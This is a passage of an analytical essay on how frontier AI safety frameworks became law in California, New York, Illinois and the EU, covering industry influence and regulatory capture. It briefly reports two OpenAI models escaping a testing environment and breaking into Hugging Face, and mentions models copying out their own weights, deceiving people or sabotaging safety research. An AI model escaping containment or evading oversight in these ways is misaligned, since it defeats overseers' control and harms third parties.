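California did add its own definition of catastrophic risk. The law covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. A framework that ignores nuclear weapons therefore cannot satisfy the law, whatever thresholds the developer sets.

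### What nine frameworks have in common

CSIS compared the obligations in nine texts, covering developments up to June 2026. Six were state bills, from California (SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047), New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the EU Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, a proposal for legislation that Anthropic published in 2025.

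All nine share four obligations. The developer writes a safety framework, assesses the risks of its models, takes measures to reduce those risks, and publishes the framework, if only in redacted form. The texts differ much more over whom and what they cover:

- **Models.** The EU sets a lower compute threshold than California, and its AI Office can also designate a smaller model. The final New York law uses California's threshold and revenue test.
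- **Risks.** The state bills cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, and most add loss of control. The EU adds large-scale manipulation and other risks to society.
- **Harms.** American bills look for dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage. In the EU, a single death or a serious breach of fundamental rights can count as a serious incident.
- **Duty-holders.** California and New York regulate developers only, while Illinois also places duties on the outside evaluators who check them.

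The choice of compute threshold greatly affects how many models a law covers. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which estimates training compute from public information, listed three models above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more between that and the EU's 10²⁵. CSIS inferred that California's SB 53 would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI. That must be too few, because Anthropic has published a framework to comply with the law. Outsiders' estimates are unreliable when developers disclose little about training.

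The agreement among the nine is also less impressive than it looks, because they did not reach the same answer independently. Two thirds of the sample are American state bills, whose sponsors watched one another. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" in which other states moved quickly towards SB 53 once California had settled its final text. CSIS also chose Anthropic's proposal over other company documents because Anthropic had addressed it to legislators.

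The template's figure of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, not from a company, and most of the state bills still use it. CSIS thinks companies and governments developed the common approach together, and doubts that the EU exported it.

Anthropic's 2025 proposal was close to the eventual law, SB 53. As Anthropic summarises it, the proposal would require the largest developers to publish a framework and to release a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, with each new model. It would also protect whistleblowers, make it illegal to lie about compliance, keep the standards flexible and exempt smaller companies. SB 53 has a counterpart to each of these provisions. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and to describe how they protect unreleased weights. CSIS found it surprising that Anthropic's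 proposal had no security requirement.

A close match does not prove that California copied the proposal. SB 53 dates from January 2025, and in June the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 recommended greater transparency. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the bill as an attempt to carry out that group's report. The legislature's own finding about best practice is stronger evidence of company influence.

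When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic also argued that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other developers already followed. It warned that without a law, competition would give developers a growing reason to cut back on safety and disclosure, whereas a law would let them compete on a "level playing field". The argument may well be right, and it also suits a company that already bears the cost of these practices and would like its rivals to bear it too. In Gramsci's account, a hegemonic claim must be both right and useful to the group that makes it.

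For Europe, CSIS cites a 2025 study by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who compared several companies' public frameworks with the safety measures in the EU Code. They found "a great deal of alignment". CSIS gives no figure for the overlap, and overlap between the documents does not show who influenced whom. Anthropic, for example, revised its policy twice in the months before the Code came out.

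Regulators now influence company frameworks too. METR, which helped invent these frameworks, offers companies a template that draws mainly on a regulator's code.

### A rule that the company writes for itself

SB 53 lists ten topics a framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally. The company decides what to write about each topic, and only the state Attorney General can sue it for failing to follow what it wrote. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

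This approach lets a legislature regulate a technology it does not understand in detail, and the law can keep up as companies learn. It also means two companies can have different legal duties under the same statute. A developer that promises a lot risks more penalties than one that promises little, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

The company must review its framework every year. It can change the framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days.

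American regulators have long pursued companies that break their own published privacy policies. Similarly holding AI developers to their own published documents is therefore not, by itself, a sign that they have unusual influence over lawmakers.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision is a good test of how much the device keeps fixed. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections already in force. It moved stronger protection against theft of its weights by states to the industry-wide recommendations, and said it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also removed the language implying that it would pause if it could not control the risks.

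Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In place of the old commitment, it promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and an overall assessment of its models' risks every three to six months.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. But they worried that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without offering anything in return.

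Anthropic's legal duties did not change when the document did. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, the company had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. California's Attorney General can hold Anthropic to the framework, but the Responsible Scaling Policy, which other companies imitated and legislators largely modeled the law on, has no legal force of its own in the state.

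The two documents have since diverged. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, along with its references to cyber operations. The compliance framework still covers all of them, as one would expect from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. By July 2026 Anthropic was describing the framework as also covering harmful manipulation, a risk that appears in the EU Code but not in SB 53. The company seems to be taking content from the law as well as contributing to it.

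The law would have done little to protect the pause commitment, however. If Anthropic had used the Responsible Scaling Policy as its SB 53 framework, the Attorney General could have enforced the commitment, with its exceptions, for as long as it stood. But Anthropic could still have removed it by publishing the new text and its reasons within 30 days, and it published both anyway. In December the company had praised SB 53 because it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly". That is accurate, since the law requires developers to announce that they are weakening or dropping a commitment but doesn't prevent them from doing so. The changelog in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions since February.

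A dispute over an OpenAI model raised a different question about who decides what a company's framework means. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this level required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not implemented them. If the group was right, OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53.

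OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently over long periods, which it judged the model could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it relied on proxies, with no definitive test for such autonomy. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* complains that companies write the standards by which others grade them. This case shows that they also get the first say in interpreting those standards, and a court would have to reject OpenAI's reading of its own text before imposing a penalty.

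Frameworks can still constrain a developer. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Critics whom Fortune (2026) interviewed thought the incident showed that OpenAI had already passed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The following month OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold, and the company paused some internal work on Astra until stronger security controls were in place.

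OpenAI then asked California to tighten SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity rules. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

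Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could work as a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might be necessary. The barrier is modest for now because the framework requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would become a serious concern if California extended the duties to smaller firms. OpenAI was asking the state to regulate how developers train and test models, but not to take over the decision to release them.

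### The European Code and Meta's refusal

The EU's AI Act gives developers of the largest models four broad duties: to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The Code of Practice supplies the detail. Experts wrote at least three drafts of it while companies, academics and civil society groups commented.

The companies had considerable access. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites criticism that the process favoured industry over civil society. But the companies did not win every argument. Industry objected that mandatory outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired one of the working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code requires outside evaluation, except for models similar to ones already judged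 safe and for developers that cannot find qualified evaluators.

The Code also gives companies less discretion than SB 53 does. According to Kodama and Chen, a signatory can choose its own security goal, but the goal must at least cover non-state outside attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy out its own weights. The Code recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

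In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief of global affairs, said the company would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta already had its own safety framework.

Meta still has to show the AI Office that it complies with the Act, and the office may ask for access to Meta's models more often. Meta can show compliance through a gap analysis that compares its own measures with those in the Code. The Code therefore serves as a standard even for a developer that rejects it. In Gramscian terms, most of the companies consented, and the law can still compel the one that did not.

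It is still unclear how firmly the Code is established. The Commission has expected signatories to follow it since August 2025, but enforcement was due to begin only in August 2026. On that timetable, the Commission had been able to enforce the Code for about four months by December 2026. Companies did most of their work under the Code so far before the Commission could penalise them.

### New York follows California

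Newsom hoped other states would imitate SB 53. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented it as a blueprint in the absence of a federal law. New York was the first to follow it, and had to change its own bill considerably to do so.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the deployment of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the amendments removed the ban on deployment, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk and its revenue test in place of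 New York's.

The legislature took up the amendment in January 2026, and Hochul signed it in March. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this a remarkably rapid case of the "Sacramento Effect", California's pull on other states' laws. Once California had a law, any different rule in New York would have left developers with two sets of obligations. That was an argument for matching California's lighter law, so companies did not have to persuade each legislature from scratch.

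New York kept a few requirements of its own. Developers there must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and their frameworks must be more detailed. The state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules, including new reporting requirements. This may be the most important difference, because the department can add requirements without waiting for a company to revise its document.

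Published start dates for SB 53 and the RAISE Act differ. Kodama and Chen give 1 January 2027 for the RAISE Act, which is consistent with the later amendment. The Future of Privacy Forum, writing before the legislature adopted the changes, expected New York to follow "shortly" after California. CSIS gives January 2027 for SB 53, probably confusing it with the RAISE Act, since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

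The template has since reached Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. CSIS finds the same core obligations in the draft's section on frontier models, together with a three-year block on state laws about AI development.

### The only practice available?

The simplest explanation for all this is that legislators wanted to regulate a new technology and wrote the developers' practice into law because only the developers had any experience of managing its worst risks. This explanation needs no theory of hegemony, and California gives nearly the same one in its findings. A legislature that ignored the existing frameworks and invented its own thresholds for biological weapons might well have done worse.

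Legislators could also draw on how the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices. The agency reviews devices before they reach the market and can order recalls afterwards. Rost points out that it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025. But most of these do one narrow task, and none use generative AI. A legislator could reasonably doubt that the agency's methods would work for a general-purpose model.

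Calling the companies' practice tested is also generous. Developers had used their frameworks, and Anthropic had activated stronger safeguards under one, but nobody had shown that frameworks prevent catastrophes. CSIS cites ratings by the nonprofit SaferAI, which judged every company's risk management weak or very weak and gave the highest-rated company 34 percent.

The larger difficulty for this explanation is that the American laws left out part of the existing practice. Companies had promised at Seoul to stop when safeguards fail, and most of the published frameworks contained some version of this rule. If legislators had simply copied what the developers were doing, the laws should include it too. But SB 53 does not, and New York's governor had a related ban removed. CSIS thinks provisions of this kind failed because industry opposed them and they looked too prescriptive.

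California's legislators can fairly reply that SB 53 makes a stop rule binding on any developer that keeps one in its framework. But the developer can remove the rule, and Anthropic's voluntary policy shows how quickly a leading company can conclude that it should. Signatories to the EU Code cannot delete its stop rule, although they still judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable.

The American laws adopted the parts of company practice that developers were content to see enforced, and left developers to decide whether to train or release a model. The theory predicts this, but so does ordinary lobbying, in which companies fight hardest against the rules that would hurt them most. The two explanations differ on what legislators believed. Lobbying can succeed if legislators merely give way, but hegemony requires that they came to see the developers' approach as the reasonable one,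 which means somebody had to introduce them to it.

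## The people and organisations that carry the norms

CSIS argues that European and American rules look alike because many of the same people worked on them, and it cites Yoshua Bengio and Rishi Bommasani. Bengio supported SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, and soon after the veto he began chairing the EU Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the expert report behind SB 53.

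According to CSIS, the overlap extends beyond two researchers to civil society groups, many of which took part in both the Code and the debates over state bills. Some of these groups shared philanthropic funders. The same few companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave their views in all of these processes. CSIS doesn't name the groups or the funders, so this part of its finding is hard to check. Shared personnel are also normal in a small technical field, and in 2024 governments had few people to ask for advice on testing frontier models.

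The theory predicts, more narrowly, that people connected to the developers supply the concepts and tests that officials then write into rules. A list of names common to both groups can't confirm this without some evidence of which concepts and tests the officials got from those people.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, which the developers own, is the clearest link between them and officials. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first safety framework, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each company, most of them policy executives, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The Forum is small, with revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year.

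In the same report, the Forum claims "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". This overstates its role, because three of its members already had frameworks by May 2024, and the Forum's first brief on what a framework should contain dates from November 2024. Its contribution was to turn several companies' practices into a common one.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a definition of red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) from October 2023, guidance on measuring training compute from May 2024, and classifications of safety tests from December 2024. In May 2025 the Forum published a threshold for biological risk, the point at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. It had prepared the threshold in regular meetings between company staff and outside biosafety experts, and described it as an "emerging industry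 consensus".

The Forum also took its work to officials. It was a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium in February 2024, commented on federal guidance about misuse of models later that year, and testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Officials therefore received the companies' definitions, but these records don't prove that they adopted them. Nobody has traced a clause of the EU Code or SB 53 to a Forum brief, whereas one can trace the 10²⁶ threshold to Biden's executive order.

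The three leading developers now want a body with more authority. In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. They agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but not on the US government's role (Constantin, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, 2026). By September the companies were working together on a proposal from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers (AFP, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

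*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight of this body. They have since decided to go ahead without it and hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Under this plan, the body would be more independent than FINRA, on which it is modelled, because FINRA answers to a federal agency.

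Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, had described this pattern in early 2024 in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*. She argued that without coordinated regulation, companies create their own standard-setting forums, which become "the de facto center for industry governance". The planned authority would fit her description closely. But if governments already accepted the companies' leadership without question, the companies would have less need to build their own authority.

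### Testers, officials and funders

METR, the nonprofit that helped Anthropic write the first framework, works with both developers and regulators. Chris Painter of METR spoke at an event on harmonising frameworks that the Forum held during the Paris summit in February 2025. METR says it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It is therefore connected to the companies mostly through access and shared ideas.

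Government institutes have recruited people who have worked at AI companies. Paul Christiano led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models safe, then founded the nonprofit whose evaluation team became METR. He was also a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board, a role he gave up in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British institute. People also move from the institutes to companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, later joined Anthropic.

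Governments had good reason to hire people who had learned safety testing in or near the AI companies, since most people who had tested frontier models had done so at a developer or with a developer's help. But this meant that governments learned what a safety test looks like from those same people.

Philanthropic money connects some of the same organisations. The Forum's four founding companies paid into a $12 million AI Safety Fund alongside Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The independent Meridian Institute ran the fund until 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over the fund, so the companies' own association now manages grants for research on their products.

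Tallinn is the best example of a funder active on both sides of the Atlantic. He led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation in Washington and Brussels. The institute has become a public critic of Anthropic, although Tallinn's money helped to build both. This makes it hard to predict people's arguments from their sources of funding.

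### What passes along the links

Influence over the agenda comes first, because officials must define the problem before they can write a rule. The Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* describes a May 2023 Senate hearing where Senator John Kennedy asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to "tell us what rules to implement". Thirteen of the 22 reported guests at a closed Senate forum that September were technology chief executives. The article argues that governments treat these executives as impartial experts even though they sell the product.

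Being asked for advice is not the same as having it followed, however. Congress never adopted the licensing that Altman wanted.

Definitions and tests influence the law less visibly. The AI Safety Fund paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, for which the research group SecureBio put together 322 questions on practical problems in working with viruses. Both companies and regulators can use it. Even if the test is excellent, a regulator that has it will find it easier to write rules about biological weapons than about a harm no one has built a test for. The choice of what to measure can therefore narrow the law without anyone arguing for that.

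Companies can also lend staff to government or pay for them. A policy expert in the capture research described below said that some government roles have no public funding and depend on outside money. A former congressional staffer thought that extra technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes made "the most extreme" forms of regulation less likely. That could mean that industry had softened the rules or that better-informed staff had caught bad ideas.

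Access is the hardest of these dependencies to escape, because outsiders can examine a closed model before release only if the developer lets them. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the American institute is now called, has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending it. That is a reason for suspicion, but evidence of influence would require a case in which an evaluator changed a finding or lost access after publishing an unwelcome one.

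### Research on regulatory capture

Scholars have studied many of these channels under the name "regulatory capture". Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Hegemony does not require such an outcome, so a rule that developers promoted would still be hegemonic if it protected the public well, though it would not count as capture.

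Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. None of the experts worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academia in 10 and the management of information in 9. Some pointed to company documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and one said that such announcements essentially set the agenda for regulation. The interviews took place more than a year before California passed SB 53.

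Most of the interviewees nevertheless did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that rules would be weak or absent, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. None suggested that regulators identified with the industry, which is some evidence against a shared outlook between the two, at least at that date. The sample was small and partly chosen for convenience, and the interviewer showed people a list of mechanisms before asking which mattered. The counts therefore reflect what informed people suspected and can't show how often each mechanism changed a rule.

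For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 capture mechanisms and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they seemed relevant, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team found 249 instances, and the most common kinds were influence over public debate and knowledge, and attempts to get around existing law.

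The method has weaknesses, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure the extent of capture. Two people coded each article, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had collected but in 3% of the Reuters sample, so the results depend heavily on which articles are chosen.

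The most frequent argument was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape. Companies that make these arguments are resisting rules, whereas a hegemonic group would offer its own rules to everyone. AI companies have done both, sometimes within the same company, but capture through resistance to rules does little to explain why safety frameworks spread.

The newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. If companies controlled regulators by supplying most of the expertise, their comments should be full of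 research. Tran and colleagues conclude there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture.

Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies leave the formal case to their associations. That would make a body like the Frontier Model Forum more important than its members' own comments. However, the study covers only federal agencies, while safety frameworks became law through state legislatures and the EU. A source that a regulator receives may also have no effect on the rule.

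Together, the three studies give better evidence of agenda-setting than of control. The interviews give some evidence that company practices shaped what legislators thought possible, and the comments give evidence against the idea that regulators hear about AI only from developers.

### Are the experts the companies' intellectuals?

The Forum's staff clearly qualify as organic intellectuals, since their job is to give the developers common concepts and present them to the state. METR fits only partly, because it gave developers a way to organise their safety work and justify it in public, but also gave outsiders a way to check what the developers had promised.

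Bengio is a poor fit for the role of an adviser who simply passes on the developers' views. He is a professor in Montreal, he backed a bill that much of the industry fought, and he opposed letting companies assess themselves under the Code.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, makes a broader objection in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that experts with no company ties are as worried as those with them, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put at least a 10% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

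The survey is strong evidence against the claim that companies invented the danger to sell their products, but weaker evidence against Gramsci's theory, which doesn't require a conspiracy. It also covers only the danger, so a researcher who believes that AI might kill everyone could still think that a document written by the developer is a poor way to prevent it.

Striking evidence of independence came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI even as it warned that such AI could escape control. They also said it had weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, led the effort, and more than 1,000 people signed within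 a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Several signatories came from inside the network, including Irving; Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher; Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute; and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, which had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In 2023 the same Center had organised a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. If these people formed a bloc with Anthropic then, part of that bloc had since broken away.

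Rivalry among developers may explain a little of this. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, signed, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, has advised xAI. But the signatories also include mathematicians, novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal, so the effort was not a competitor's campaign.

A Gramscian would reply that people can disagree bitterly and still reinforce the assumptions they share. Here, those assumptions are that the gravest dangers lie in what the most advanced models can do, that tests can find those dangers, and that the developer should write the plan for handling them while others check. Critics who accuse Anthropic of weakening its pledges accept the pledges as the right standard. SB 1047, which the Center's political arm co-sponsored, would also have had developers write their own safety protocols, in addition to its shutdown requirement. On this reading, the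 critics are asking for a stricter version of the same arrangement.

The reply works for some signatories and fails for others. The leaders of PauseAI, who want to stop frontier development altogether, signed the statement. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that depends on openly shared models. They don't agree on any frame. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything". This disagreement also keeps the statement well short of a counter-hegemony, because its signatories share an opponent but no programme for governing AI.

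The reply can also accommodate any criticism. If both agreement and disagreement count as evidence of hegemony, the claim is no longer empirical. It needs to be tested against evidence that could either support or contradict it.

The most direct evidence would be successive drafts of the Code and the state bills, with the comments on each. These could show whether officials took their thresholds from developers and the Forum or reached the same ones by another route. Career records would also help. If governments keep appointing people who signed the November statement, and developers keep giving those people access to models, then a place in the network does not depend on loyalty to the companies. It would also be useful to know what officials concluded when their advisers came from fields such as aviation or medicine and had never worked with a frontier developer.

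Some evidence comes from cases where experts and developers wanted different things. Bengio supported SB 1047, which did not become law, and outside evaluation in Europe, where he got most of what he wanted. If developers led the state through these experts, the laws should follow the experts' advice closely. In California, the law that passed fell short of what Bengio had supported, which suggests that developers influenced the governor by some route other than Bengio. A Gramscian could still argue that expert support for the general approach made the weaker law respectable. That argument depends on which of the critics' demands legislators kept or dropped.

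## What critics asked for and what the laws kept

If developers co-opt their critics, the laws should contain the critics' vocabulary but not the demands that most threatened developers. California's SB 1047 is a good baseline for testing this because its supporters put almost everything they wanted into that one bill in 2024. One can then compare each demand with the laws that passed.

### SB 1047 and the campaign against it

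The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The duty did not apply to copies that other people had downloaded.

The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and the Attorney General could have asked for the auditor's unredacted report.

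Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, adds that these companies would have needed the ability to shut down the machines doing the training. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the definition of a covered model.

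OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047. According to the AI Now Institute, prominent Democrats did too. Nancy Pelosi criticised it, and eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that it could hurt California's "innovation economy". Anthropic first opposed it, then told Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. The bill included a release ban and a shutdown duty, so the institute undersells it by describing it as a narrow bill about documentation and review.

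Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave his own account in a post in December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), reports that he had expected a veto of the bill, which would regulate Anthropic, unless at least one large AI company was neutral. He therefore sketched several alternative structures for the bill and discussed them with its sponsor while the legislature was still considering it. He also wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and telephoned the governor.

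Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state needed safety protocols, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The same objection applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later, because it is also limited to the largest models and puts its main duties on the largest companies. SB 53 requires much less of developers, which suggests that the duties in SB 1047 troubled him more than its scope did. A governor might also reasonably accept a narrow law more readily when it requires little.

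### Where each demand went

The table follows the main demands in SB 1047 into the three state laws that passed.

| Demand in SB 1047 | In the laws of California, New York and Illinois | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A written safety protocol, published with redactions | All three require one, under the name of a framework | Survived |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California and Illinois have it, New York does not | Mostly survived |
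| Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | New York and Illinois kept 72 hours, California allows 15 days | Survived, softer in California |
| A yearly independent audit | Illinois only, from 2028 | Softened |
| A state board with a say over which models the law covers | No board, though New York's financial regulator can make rules | Softened |
| No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | New York's legislature passed a ban, then removed it at the governor's request | Disappeared |
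| The ability to shut a model down | None requires it | Disappeared |
| Duties on computing providers | None | Disappeared |

The demands that the laws dropped would all have restricted the training, running or release of a model, while most of those they kept concern what a developer writes down and whom it tells.

Legislators weakened some demands in stages. By July 2025, SB 53 had reduced the shutdown duty to a question about whether the developer could shut its models down, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Under the same draft, a developer that deployed a model despite a catastrophic risk had to publish its reasoning, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden the release. The Illinois law, which largely follows California's, requires summaries of risk assessments but not this reasoning.

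The shutdown demand has since returned in Congress. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that in September 2026 Representative Ted Lieu again called for a "kill switch" in federal law.

### The long argument over audits

Outside audits are the hardest case for a simple story of dilution, because legislators kept removing them and advocates kept bringing them back.

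After the veto, Newsom's expert group recommended third-party assessments, and in July 2025 an Assembly committee wrote yearly audits into SB 53. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The auditor would have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol, while SB 1047's auditor would also have checked whether it had obeyed the release ban.

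The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. These positions concerned the whole bill, so they don't show who persuaded legislators to take the audits back out before the final vote.

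An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required audits. CSIS reports "fierce opposition" to them, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes their removal to months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. The EU Code falls in between. Bengio won a requirement for outside evaluation over industry's objections, but it has exceptions.

In February 2025, Representative Daniel Didech introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which would have required a yearly audit and a public risk report every 90 days. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, keeps the yearly audit but replaces the public reports with summaries that developers send to the state, normally every three months. These summaries cover the risks from developers' internal use of models and are exempt from freedom-of-information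 requests.

SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to Anintent, which cites NBC News. Much of the technology industry opposed it, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. The radio station My Rewind 93.5 reports that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, the state's emergency agency and Anthropic. The amendments clarified who could conduct an audit, what it should include and how to protect company secrets. Lawmakers also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

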